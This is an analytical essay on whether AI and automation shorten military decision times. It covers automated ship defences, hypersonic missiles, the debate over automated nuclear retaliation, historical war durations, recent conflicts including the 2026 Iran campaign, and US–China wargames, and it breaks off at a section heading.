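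A navy can also gain time by putting radar on an aircraft. From 9,000 metres, the radar could detect the same low-flying missile about 400 km away, which would increase the warning time from 28 seconds to nearly seven minutes. The aircraft would have to send the missile's track to the ship by radio, which an enemy would try to jam, and the ship would need an interceptor that can hit a target beyond its own horizon. Unusual weather sometimes bends radar beams so that they reach tens of miles past a ship's normal horizon, according to the naval forum CIMSEC, but a captain can't count on it.

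### When many objects arrive at once

Air defenders can face the same kind of backlog as officers approving targets. An operator who needs 30 seconds to judge each object clears 120 an hour, so if 150 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by 30 every hour.

Queues also form below the operator's limit, because objects don't arrive evenly. If 110 an hour appear at random moments, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of nearly three minutes. At 60 an hour, the average wait is 15 seconds. A headquarters that plans to keep its operators busy all the time should therefore expect long delays.

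A missile raid is harder because the missiles arrive together. If twelve cross the horizon at once at 300 metres per second, a single operator can judge three of them before the rest hit. More operators would help only if no two ever chose the same missile. Alternatively, one officer could approve a response to the whole raid and let software assign an interceptor to each missile. Approving strikes in bundles, which worried Hill and Gerras, is less dangerous here because every object in the bundle is flying at the ship.

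A ship can run out of interceptors, so someone still has to decide which objects to fire them at. CBS News reported that American ships in the Red Sea fired about 100 Standard missiles, which can cost $4 million each, sometimes at drones that could cost about $10,000.

### How ships and batteries already fire by themselves

Navies solved part of this problem decades ago. According to a naval training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the Phalanx automatically determines whether targets are threats, fires at them and checks whether it has destroyed them, though an operator can override it. The Ship Self-Defense System connects several weapons. According to another training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, it either recommends a response to operators or, in automatic mode, fires missiles, jams the attacker and releases decoys by itself.

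Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, can track more than 100 targets and automates the work from detection to kill, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Navy combat systems of this kind rely on "doctrine", rules that the crew enters beforehand. These rules select and adjust the system's automatic reactions, according to a specification for Navy manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*. For example, a rule might make the ship fire at anything that approaches from the north below 50 metres at more than 250 metres per second and doesn't answer a friendly identification signal. The captain might switch this rule on in a dangerous strait and off near an airport.

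The Patriot battery, which also has an automatic mode, sorts objects by features such as speed, height and flight path. Automatic mode suits ballistic missiles best, because they leave little time for a decision and don't look like aircraft. It is riskier when the target might be a friendly plane, and later accidents show that the software can confuse planes with missiles.

In all these systems, a person makes the important decision hours or days earlier, when there is time to think and consult a lawyer. But the captain must then predict what an attack will look like and what harmless things might look the same. Engineers have long wanted to keep commanders involved. In a Johns Hopkins paper from the 1990s, Ousborne called more automation essential for shortening a ship's reaction time, but also wanted features that would let commanders direct and monitor the automation.

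### Tasks that take hours or days

At 28 km/h, ships need nearly six hours to cross 160 km of water, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait. A destroyer that has fired most of its interceptors usually has to sail to a port to reload, which takes days. Repairing or resupplying a force can take longer. AI might plan these jobs better, but it can't make the ships faster.

The same kind of ship can have seconds for one decision and hours for another. In April 2026 the destroyer USS Spruance, of the same class as the Carney, was helping to blockade Iranian ports. Its crew had time to ask Washington before disabling the propulsion of an Iranian-flagged commercial ship, which they had warned repeatedly over six hours, according to U.S. Central Command.

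Attacks on distant targets are usually slow too, and speeding up one step of the kill chain may matter little. Suppose the whole chain takes 100 minutes, including 10 for a commander's decision. If software makes the decision instantly, the chain takes 90 minutes and is 1.11 times as fast (100 ÷ 90). If drone and missile flights take 60 of the 100 minutes, halving that time would cut the chain to 70 minutes and make it 1.43 times as fast, and the commander would still make the decision.

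The decision matters more as the other steps get shorter. If engineers cut everything else to 10 minutes, a 10-minute decision takes up half the total time, and removing it makes the whole process twice as fast. Faster missiles shorten one of the other steps, the flight to the target. *Analyzing the Potential Disruptive Effects of Hypersonic Missiles on Strategy* (Sugden, 2021) reports that the AGM-183, a hypersonic missile the US Air Force was developing, was meant to hit targets as far as 1,600 km away within 10 to 12 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would need about 107 minutes to cover that distance. Even with a faster missile, saving 10 minutes on the decision matters only if the target would have escaped in that time.

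Uncertainty about who may make a decision can also lengthen it. Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, deputy head of the US command that defends North America, was asked whether its air-defence arm had the sensors, authorities and decision speed to stop a swarm of cheap drones launched in or near the United States. He answered "No", according to 256 Today's *‘We are ill-equipped’*. A government could give local commanders permission in advance to shoot over an American town, which better software could not do.

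### Jammed weapons and computer networks

Some weapons need autonomy even when there is plenty of time. A cruise missile takes about 33 minutes to fly 500 km at 250 metres per second, and a target ship moving at 28 km/h travels nearly 16 km in that time. If jamming stops anyone from sending the missile an updated position, it has to find the ship by itself. Faster decisions at headquarters wouldn't help the missile, nor would they help Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing the link to their operators.

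Cyber defence may differ from missile defence, because an attack on a network has no flight time. The Slammer worm of January 2003 at first doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, if an administrator takes a minute to approve a response, the number of infected machines can grow more than 100 times. A mistaken response also usually does less harm than a mistaken missile launch, since somebody can reconnect a computer that software has wrongly cut off. Both facts favour automation, but they apply less well to a slow intrusion, in which a spy may spend months inside a network, or to a response that shuts down an army's own supply system during a battle.

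### Do hypersonic missiles shorten the warning?

Hypersonic missiles travel at least five times the speed of sound, or about a mile a second, and can manoeuvre in flight. Officials often argue that these missiles have made human decisions too slow, as Emil Michael did with his 90-second scenario. Long-range ballistic missiles have flown at similar or higher speeds since the 1950s.

The longest-range type is the boost-glide missile, in which a rocket releases a glider that coasts through the upper atmosphere. These gliders are no faster than ballistic warheads, and the United States would probably detect their launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But defenders would find it harder to predict where the glider was going.

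Tracy and Wright's *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021) compares the modelled flight times of an American test glider and a ballistic warhead of the same mass, launched on the same rocket. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived a little sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc, because the arc is a longer path. It arrived later than a warhead on a depressed trajectory, a flatter path that stays mostly above the atmosphere, because drag slows the glider. A glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

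Drag also heats the glider until it glows in infrared. Tracy and Wright estimated that the older American warning satellites could see it for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that newer ones could follow it almost all the way. They had to infer the satellites' sensitivity from public information. Scientific American's *Hypersonic Weapons Can’t Hide from New Eyes in Space*, however, describes the Pentagon detecting the launch and then losing the glider until late in its flight.

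The disagreement matters much more for shooting the glider down than for knowing that an attack has begun. Under the horizon formula, a ground radar would first detect a glider flying at a height of 37 km when it was about 810 km away. At 3.5 km per second, a speed that Tracy and Wright's model gives for that height, the glider would arrive in about four minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* points out that such late detection leaves minimal time to launch interceptors. Michael's 90 seconds could be realistic for this last part of the flight. It is far too short for the whole flight of a missile from China to Guam or the American mainland, and satellites would probably have given warning at launch.

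Current designs of hypersonic cruise missiles, which use an engine to fly through the atmosphere, take longer than gliders to cover the same distance, according to *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024). The paper quotes an American programme manager who expected such a missile to travel roughly 1,000 km in 10 to 12 minutes. An ordinary cruise missile needs more than an hour for the same trip, but it may give its target less warning, because warning time depends at least as much on when somebody notices the missile as on how fast it flies. Satellites have difficulty seeing an ordinary cruise missile's launch, and if nobody notices the missile before it crosses a ship's horizon, the crew has 92 seconds.

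Other developments could reduce warning more than gliders do. Russia plans to give its Sarmat missile the ability to fly a partial orbit and approach the United States from the south, where it might avoid the older warning radars, according to General Gregory M. Guillot, who heads the US command responsible for defending North America (*Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, 2026). Solid fuel shortens the warning before launch because a crew can prepare the missile faster, and Guillot has warned of this with North Korea's newest long-range missiles (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Sugden considers an attack on the warning satellites themselves, timed to coincide with a missile strike, a greater risk than hypersonic speed alone. Faster software would help little against such an attack because it would have lost the data it needed.

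### Nuclear warning and "attack-time compression"

The most extreme proposal to come from these worries is to automate nuclear retaliation. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that new weapons are shrinking the time American leaders have to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders, which it calls "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. Much of that time goes to confirming the attack and reaching the president, who may have at most six minutes to decide.

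Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president could choose responses in advance and let an AI system detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, their follow-up in War on the Rocks five years later, adds safeguards. Several different algorithms would have to agree about the data, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. In manual mode, the system would only show the president the response he had chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, which he could switch on during a crisis, it would order that response itself.

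Their evidence that time is shrinking is mixed. They quote an engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At a mile a second, the missile would cover about 580 km in that time, so the ship or submarine firing it would have to be fairly near the American coast. This is a real danger to Washington, but it doesn't mean a missile from Russia now arrives in six minutes instead of 30.

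O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet?* that little has changed. He says gliders are slower than traditional long-range missiles and so give the president more time. Tracy and Wright's later calculations support this only when gliders are compared with missiles on depressed trajectories. O'Brien's point about cruise missiles is stronger, since submarines have been able to fire them at Washington for decades. He also doubts that an automated system could cope with a nuclear crisis, when an enemy would be destroying sensors and feeding false information to those that survived. Lowther and McGiffin mention AI's success at the board game Go, but O'Brien points out that a Go player always knows where the pieces are.

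The time a president has to decide depends on whether the response must come before the warheads land. American missiles in silos could be destroyed in the attack, so a president who wants to use them has only minutes. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate hours or days later, if someone with authority were still alive and able to reach them. O'Brien therefore prefers to protect that person and the communications, with mobile command posts, backup links and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also suggests giving submarine captains a sealed letter with orders to follow if the government is destroyed. Britain already does this, and the prime minister can take as long as needed to write the letter.

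Lowther and McGiffin also consider a stronger second-strike force, but object that it would mean accepting many American deaths before responding. An automated response would not prevent those deaths either, because it would not stop the incoming warheads. It could launch the silo missiles before they were hit, which might deter an enemy who knew this, but a false alarm in automatic mode could start a nuclear war. A captain who lets the Phalanx fire by itself accepts some risk of a mistaken shot because the ship may sink if nobody shoots in time. A president whose submarines can still retaliate the next day has much less to gain from responding instantly.

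AI could help the president without making the decision. Automation is already part of many warning systems, including the radars that detect launches, according to the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited*. A president with six minutes to decide would have eight if better software confirmed an attack or exposed a false alarm two minutes sooner.

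## How fast and how long recent wars have been

Missile speeds and radar ranges limit how long a crew has to respond, but nothing comparable limits how long a war lasts. That depends on what each side wants and what losses it can bear, so the best guide is the length of earlier wars.

### How long wars between states last

The Correlates of War project keeps the most widely used list of wars. *Durations of wars* (2026), an analysis on a statistics blog, covers the listed wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The median war lasted 139 days. The mean was much higher, at 408 days, because a few wars went on for years. The shortest was the four-day "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969, and the longest was the main phase of the Vietnam War, at 3,734 days.

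The blog's analysis shows no trend in duration over those 180 years, although armies went from muskets to guided missiles. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that faster weapons shorten wars. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found that the median war between states after 1945 lasted less than three months. Many of those wars matched a strong state against a weak one. Others ended when the superpowers pressed for a ceasefire, as in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, but nobody could force one on the United States and China in that way.

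*A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) checked the list's 95 wars and found that more than 30% needed a correction to at least one important entry, such as who took part, who won or whether the war belonged on the list at all. The list also excludes fighting that kills fewer than 1,000 combatants within twelve months, according to the Correlates of War codebook (2023), so a clash that leaders stop after four days and 200 deaths doesn't appear. The figures therefore probably overstate how long a typical armed clash between states lasts.

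The longer a serious war has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Wars that reached 74 days lasted a median of 261 days in total, and one in ten lasted more than 1,752 days, or nearly five years. At 74 days, the typical surviving war therefore had another 187 days to go, which is longer than a typical war lasts from start to finish. This is probably because the quick wars, in which one side collapses or neither cares enough to continue, have ended by then.

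### Why governments expect short wars

The best-known mistaken forecast of a short war dates from 1914. Germany's war plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France before most of the army turned east against Russia. Kaiser Wilhelm reportedly told departing soldiers that they would be home before the leaves fell. The war lasted more than four years.

Some people had predicted a long war. Helmuth von Moltke, who had commanded Prussia's armies in its quick victories over Austria and France, warned in 1890 that the next European war might last seven years or even thirty. Lord Kitchener, Britain's war secretary, planned in August 1914 for a war of at least three years. The historian Stig Förster found that many German staff officers also doubted the war would be short. They planned for a short war anyway, because they thought Germany would lose a long one.

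This motive could still mislead planners. A government that can win only quickly has a reason to plan for a quick war, whether or not one is likely. In February 2022, Russia's leaders expected to take Kyiv within days, but the war has lasted more than four years.

But some forecasts of short wars have been right. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Israel beat three Arab states in six days in 1967. People remember the wrong forecasts better, partly because the wars that followed them killed many more people.

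### Would a US–China war be long?

Several strategists think that a war between the United States and China would last for months or years. Andrew Krepinevich, a former Pentagon strategist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that fear of nuclear weapons might restrain both sides without ending the fighting. Neither could easily conquer the other, so the result would depend on which side could keep replacing its ships, missiles and trained people.

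Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made a more political argument in the same magazine in late 2021. They argued that China's leaders might not survive admitting defeat over Taiwan, and that the United States would be reluctant to accept losing its position in the western Pacific. Whichever side did badly in the first weeks could, in their view, pull back, rebuild and try again. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, argued more generally in 2025 that governments are repeatedly drawn to a surprise first blow and have seldom prepared for what follows when it fails to end the war.

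The opposing case is that China could win with a fait accompli, by taking Taiwan before anyone can stop it and then convincing its opponents that a counter-attack isn't worth it. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, described this danger in his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial*. Geography makes it plausible, since a ship sailing at 28 km/h needs about 12 days to reach Taiwan from Hawaii but less than a day from China's coast.

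A fait accompli, in which one side quickly seizes territory, works only if the other side accepts it. Russia seized Crimea in about three weeks in 2014, and Ukraine's forces there barely fought. Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain in a day in April 1982 and expected Britain to negotiate, but Britain sent a fleet some 13,000 km and retook the islands about ten weeks after the invasion.

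The two cases can therefore both be right. China might take Taiwan quickly and still face a long war if the United States and its allies decided to keep fighting. Wargames have explored the first weeks of such a war, but governments would decide whether to continue it, and they may not know in advance what they would do.

### Ukraine: fast strikes and a slow front

Some engagements in the war in Ukraine have been very fast. In 2022 *The Times* reported that GIS Arta, Ukrainian software that passes each target to the best-placed gun, had cut the time between spotting a target and firing from 20 minutes to one. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, reported that year that Russian artillery could hit a position about three to five minutes after a drone found it. These figures come mainly from people involved in the fighting, and nobody has published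 a large set of timed strikes, so typical strikes may be slower.

Armed drones save time in a different way, by carrying the camera and the warhead on the same aircraft, so a spotter, a headquarters and a gun crew no longer have to pass a target along. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Russia shortened the time between finding and hitting targets by using Lancet attack drones and small piloted drones this way. A drone flying at 100 km/h can reach a vehicle 10 km away in six minutes. If the drone is already overhead, the pilot may need only seconds to strike.

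Jamming can cancel these gains. Watling and Reynolds (2022) found in *Ukraine at War* that Russian electronic warfare was slowing Ukraine's kill chain too much for it to destroy Russia's artillery. A mobile gun can fire for a few minutes and drive off, so if jamming stretches the kill chain from five minutes to 20, the Ukrainian shells land on an empty field. The surviving Russian guns then stopped Ukraine from massing troops for an attack, so delays of minutes in thousands of engagements affected the whole campaign.

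This is some of the best evidence that speed matters in a war between large armies. But the delay came from broken links between drones, headquarters and guns, which a commander could not have repaired by deciding faster.

The front has moved very slowly. Russian forces took the town of Avdiivka in February 2024 and claimed Pokrovsk, a little over 40 km away, in early December 2025. Their average advance was less than 70 metres a day.

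Fast strikes help explain why the front moves slowly. The Reset's *Drone Wars*, an essay in the British politician Tom Tugendhat's newsletter, describes a strip 15 km deep along the front in which Ukraine uses uncrewed systems to find and attack anything that moves. Ukraine plans to extend the strip to 40 km. A truck at 40 km/h takes more than 22 minutes to cross 15 km, ample time for a drone that needs six minutes. A soldier on foot takes three hours. An attacking army needs to gather many soldiers and vehicles, but either side can now see and hit such a gathering long before it reaches the enemy's trenches. Both armies therefore spread out, move in very small groups and hide, all of which takes time.

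An army can fight for longer if it replaces the equipment it loses. Suppose it has 1,000 armoured vehicles, loses ten a day and receives eight new ones. It runs out after 500 days. If faster strikes raise its losses to 20 a day, it runs out after about 83. But commanders react to such losses. If they keep most vehicles out of drone range and lose only eight a day, the army never runs out, however quickly the enemy can hit the vehicles it sees. The army can also change its equipment. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) describes both sides as continually adapting to gain an advantage, and each adaptation reduces the value of the other side's last one.

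Can Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, sees the war as a step towards hyperwar. He argues that whoever can process information, command forces and strike at greater speed and scale has the advantage at every level, from the single engagement to national strategy. The evidence from engagements supports him, but the evidence from the campaign does not yet, since years of faster and faster strikes have not let either army break through and exploit the gap. He could reply that both sides sped up together, so neither gained an advantage. If so, an army may need to keep up to avoid losing, but it shouldn't expect a quick victory from doing so. The same could be true of China and the United States.

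### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with cruise missiles, drones and modern air defences. The conflict is useful evidence because the two sides were more evenly matched than those in most recent wars and both have nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction from public evidence, gives the following sequence, though many details are still disputed.

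- 22 April to 6 May. Gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended a river-sharing treaty the next day but waited 15 days before attacking.
- 7 May. Shortly after midnight, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, and avoided military bases. Within hours Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four. The daytime was fairly quiet.
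- 8 May. Overnight, Pakistan sent drones towards 15 places, by India's count. In the morning India sent drones of its own against Pakistani air-defence radars.
- 9 May. Pakistan made a similar and perhaps larger drone attack overnight, and India again replied against air defences. That evening in India, US Vice President JD Vance phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation.
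- 10 May. In the early hours, India hit at least 11 sites, including an air base near Islamabad, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. A ceasefire took effect at 5 pm, according to NDTV's *Timeline Of India-Pak 100-Hour Missile, Drone War Over Pahalgam Terror Attack* (2025).

The fighting lasted about 88 hours and killed fewer than 200 people, so it doesn't meet the Correlates of War definition of a war.

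Engagements were as short as the flight-time calculations suggest. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 300 km in under six minutes, so an air-defence crew had minutes at most. The two governments had much longer. India took more than two weeks to launch its first attack, and until the last night the main rounds came roughly half a day apart, so leaders had time to meet, assess the damage and choose the next targets. India reportedly used autonomous Harpy drones, but people still decided when each round would begin.

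Drones changed what each government decided more than how fast it decided. They let each government hit the other without risking pilots, and neither air force appears to have flown a crewed aircraft across the border. Drones also made attacks easier to deny. Pakistan publicly denied the first drone raid, so India's reply on the morning of 8 May looked to the Pakistani public like new aggression. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back. More time would not have corrected this misunderstanding, because it came from what the Pakistani government had told its people.

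The last night was faster and more confusing. Shortly after midnight, Indian defences apparently intercepted a missile about 130 km inside India. At about 1:45 am, Pakistan's military spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian soil. There seems to be no evidence for this. India hit the base near Islamabad about 45 minutes later. The spokesman may have been preparing a pretext for Pakistan's own missiles, or Pakistan may have misread signs of the coming Indian attack. If Pakistan did misread them, the crisis came close to the kind of mistake that people fear shorter decision times will cause.

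McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. She concluded that most of the escalation was deliberate, but that there were also risks of inadvertent and accidental escalation. Her interviewees had reasons to present their own side as calm and in control, and the former officials may not know what serving officials were thinking on the last night of the crisis.

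The fighting stopped through telephone calls. American officials pressed both governments, and the two armies' directors of military operations agreed the ceasefire over an existing hotline. India says it had used the same line on 7 May to tell Pakistan that its strikes were limited. Sehgal, Saifi and colleagues report in *Missiles, drones and airstrikes, until a sudden ceasefire* that the Indian and Pakistani accounts differ on some details but agree that the breakthrough began on the Saturday afternoon. McClafferty also credits narratives that let each side save face. Both governments could claim victory, partly because neither had lost territory or large numbers of troops.

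### Israel and Iran, June 2025

The next month, Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. Israel attacked on 13 June and killed many senior Iranian commanders in the first hours, and its aircraft were soon flying over Tehran with little opposition. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

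Israel's success depended heavily on months or years of preparation. Its agents had reportedly smuggled drones into Iran long before the first strike, and its intelligence services had located the commanders. This preparation let Israel act faster than Iran could respond once the attack began.

The war counts as short only if it ended with the June ceasefire. That ceasefire held until 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. In future lists of wars, the 12 days might be listed as a separate war, followed by a much longer one, or as the first round of a single conflict.

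### The 2026 air campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran is the example officials and journalists use most often to show how AI speeds up military operations. General Caine told reporters on the third day that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), described this as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). By 6 April, the campaign's 38th day, the total had passed 13,000 targets (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026).

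That is an average of about 342 targets a day, but the pace varied widely. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) gives a running total of more than 5,000 after ten days. CENTCOM's total was about 6,000 after the first 13 days and more than 11,000 on its sheet for day 29. Dividing the increase between totals by the number of days gives an approximate daily rate for each period.

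| Days of the campaign | Targets struck (approx.) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–10 | 4,000 | 440 |
| 11–13 | 1,000 | 330 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The first day was therefore about three times as busy as the average and more than four times as busy as the last nine days. It was also the day planners had spent longest preparing for. Caine said it was the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against those targets. President Trump gave the final order more than nine hours before the attack began, and B-2 bombers flew 37-hour round trips from the United States. Nobody had to choose a target in 86 seconds, which is the average interval for a thousand targets in a day.

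Quick decisions mattered more for targets that appeared during the fighting. Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were "dynamic" targets like these, according to LatestLY. That is a little over 100 a day. They could include missile launchers that would have driven away before a slower headquarters approved a strike, so they are the best place to look for an effect of AI. The Pentagon has not published how long it took to strike each target after detecting it, or how many escaped.

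### Targets struck and targets suggested

Some accounts confuse the number of targets that US forces struck with the number that AI proposed. Official counts, from Caine and the CENTCOM fact sheets, are of targets "struck". Citing the *Washington Post*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The Decoder, a technology news site, the same newspaper reported that the system suggested "hundreds" of targets, while the military struck about 1,000. The number that the software proposed is therefore uncertain.

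The number of bombs dropped can also differ from the number of targets struck. Caine said that US forces had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in about two days. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a later Pentagon court filing credited Grok, xAI's AI model, with helping to deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The two figures must measure different things. The official who gave the second was defending xAI's data centres against a lawsuit and had a reason to stress how much Grok had helped.

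### What the AI did in Iran

Maven's main job was to bring information together. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single view of the battlefield. It then identified possible targets, suggested the best unit and weapon to attack each one, and used damage reports to produce new lists within minutes. A person using Maven orders the strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Officers are supposed to review every target first, but critics, especially since a strike on a school in Minab, doubt that they had time to do this properly.

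Military staffs used the software heavily. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of the classified version rose 89% from one month to the next (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). Heavy use doesn't show how much time the software saved or whether it chose the right targets.

Craig Jones, a British scholar of war, told Fortune (2026) that the campaign would have been "impossible, or almost impossible, to do in that way" without AI. He may be right about the way the United States did it, but militaries ran large air campaigns long before Maven. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks, even though the US Navy had to fly the daily list of missions out to its aircraft carriers. Those aircraft mostly dropped unguided bombs, so each sortie hit less than one would today. A fair comparison would need to separate the effect of AI from 35 years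 of improvement in weapons, satellites and communications.

The supply of targets also may not have limited the pace. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven, the programme that produced the system, for the claim that the system has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. That is nearly 15 times the average number that US forces struck per day. If the claim is accurate, aircraft, munitions and crews were the tighter limit in Iran, and generating targets faster would have lengthened the target list without increasing the number of strikes.

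### A weaker opponent and an unfinished war

The Iran campaign was a poor test of AI under the jamming that officials expect in a near-peer war. US cyber and space forces disrupted Iranian communications and sensors before the first bombs fell, and Caine reported local air superiority within about 57 hours. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at US forces and their partners, but it couldn't destroy the satellites, networks and data centres on which Maven depends. China would try to destroy them. US forces used the AI while they could see well and communicate freely, and Iran could do neither.

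The war continued for months after the quick campaign. Hegseth told critics at the briefing on 2 March, "This is not endless". Caine said more cautiously that the objectives would take some time. A ceasefire in April halted the main bombing, but the United States then blockaded Iranian ports and fighting resumed in July. On 4 December, the war's 280th day, Iran was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until the United States met seven conditions, and US forces had turned away 163 ships, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. By then, the war had outlasted the 261-day median for wars that reach 74 days.

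After the first weeks, the main questions were how long Iran could bear the blockade and how long other countries could bear higher oil prices. Officials can't answer these questions with software that finds missile launchers. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also learned from the war that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day outlook.

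### Separating speed from other advantages

To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare campaigns that differed only in speed, and recent wars seldom allow this. The United States attacked Iran with more aircraft, better weapons, months of preparation, surprise and, soon, control of the air. Any one of these would help a force strike more targets in a day. Control of the air is especially hard to separate from speed, because a drone that can circle safely over a road will find a launcher sooner, and a bomber waiting nearby will reach it sooner, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

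India's results on 7 and 10 May 2025 are a little closer to a fair comparison, since the same two air forces fought three days apart. India lost aircraft on the first day and hit bases across Pakistan on the second. But by then it had attacked Pakistani radars and dropped its rule against striking military targets. These changes could explain the improvement even if India made decisions no faster on 10 May.

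The jamming that slowed Ukraine's kill chain in 2022 is better evidence, because it affected speed more directly than it affected the number of guns or surprise. It supports the claim that minutes matter when the target can move, but it doesn't show that removing a person from the decision would have saved the minutes that mattered.

The United States and China last fought each other in the Korean War, which Chinese troops entered in October 1950. In late November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he hoped would let some of his troops go home by Christmas. The front moved hundreds of kilometres that winter, but by the summer of 1951 it had settled near the middle of the peninsula, and the two sides fought over nearby hills for two more years while they negotiated. Korea is a weak guide to a war over Taiwan, because China then had no nuclear weapons and hardly any navy,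 but it does show that fighting between the two countries went from very fast to very slow within a year.

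## What wargames of a US–China war assume and find about speed

Planners have no recent war between the United States and China to study, so they use wargames to explore how the two countries might fight today. In a wargame, people play commanders or leaders on each side and make decisions in an imaginary war. Several public wargames offer evidence about how fast a war over Taiwan would be, but their designers determined much of that speed before play began.

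### How a wargame produces results

Each turn in a wargame represents a period of the war. Players study the situation and give orders, umpires work out the results, and the next turn starts from there. Some umpires use their own judgement, as in seminar games, while others apply fixed rules. In a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) game set in 2027, the US team chose its strategy for the first three days. Models then calculated the results of the fighting, and the same choices always produced the same results.

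In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham used rules and dice to simulate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They designed the game and ran it 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The players were outside experts and project staff.

One of their rules covers supersonic missiles fired at a group of warships. An umpire rolls a 20-sided die for each salvo of about 25 missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means the ships stop every missile, 7 to 13 means one hit, 14 to 17 means two, 18 or 19 means three, and a 20 destroys the whole group. In an example from Cancian and colleagues, Chinese bombers fire four salvoes at two destroyers and a cruiser. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, so three missiles get through and put all three ships out of action. The ships had less than a 1% chance of escaping unharmed,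 because all four rolls would have had to be 6 or lower.

That roll represents everything a crew does in the half-minute after such a missile crosses the horizon. Dice therefore settle the fastest decisions in the war, and players don't choose whether a person or a computer fires the interceptors. The rule assumes that the ship fires two interceptors at each missile and that each has a 70% chance of hitting, so together they stop 91% of the missiles they engage.

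### The designers set the clock

Each turn in the CSIS game represents three and a half days. Cancian and colleagues wanted to fit several weeks of war into one day of play, because longer games would have made 24 runs impractical. They accepted that players would give orders for half a week at a time and could not change them on the second day in response to events on the first.

This rule removes any advantage in tempo. Suppose an American headquarters can revise its plan every six hours and a Chinese one every twelve. In three and a half days, the American side could revise its plan 14 times and the Chinese side seven, but in the game each side gives one set of orders.

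Turn length also affects who seems to be winning. Most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks. If each turn had stood for 12 hours, six turns would have covered only three days. China's opening bombardment destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, but the United States and its allies typically need about ten days to sink the landing fleet. A three-day game could therefore look like a quick Chinese success even if a three-week game of the same war would look like a Chinese defeat. Cancian and colleagues write that many US–China games use short turns and cover only the first few days, when the American side is weakest.

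Designers also choose how far into the war a game starts. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a game held in October 2025 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Play began three weeks into a Chinese invasion in 2030, after both sides had lost heavily. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) reports on two exercises that began about 40 days into a war it calls "protracted". Forty days is less than a third of the 139-day median for past wars between states. The report says that 40 days may not seem long, but that a believable scenario set six months or a year into such a war would have been too hard to build. Games may concentrate on the first weeks because designers can describe those weeks convincingly, whether or not anyone expects the war to end then.

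### What decided the CSIS game

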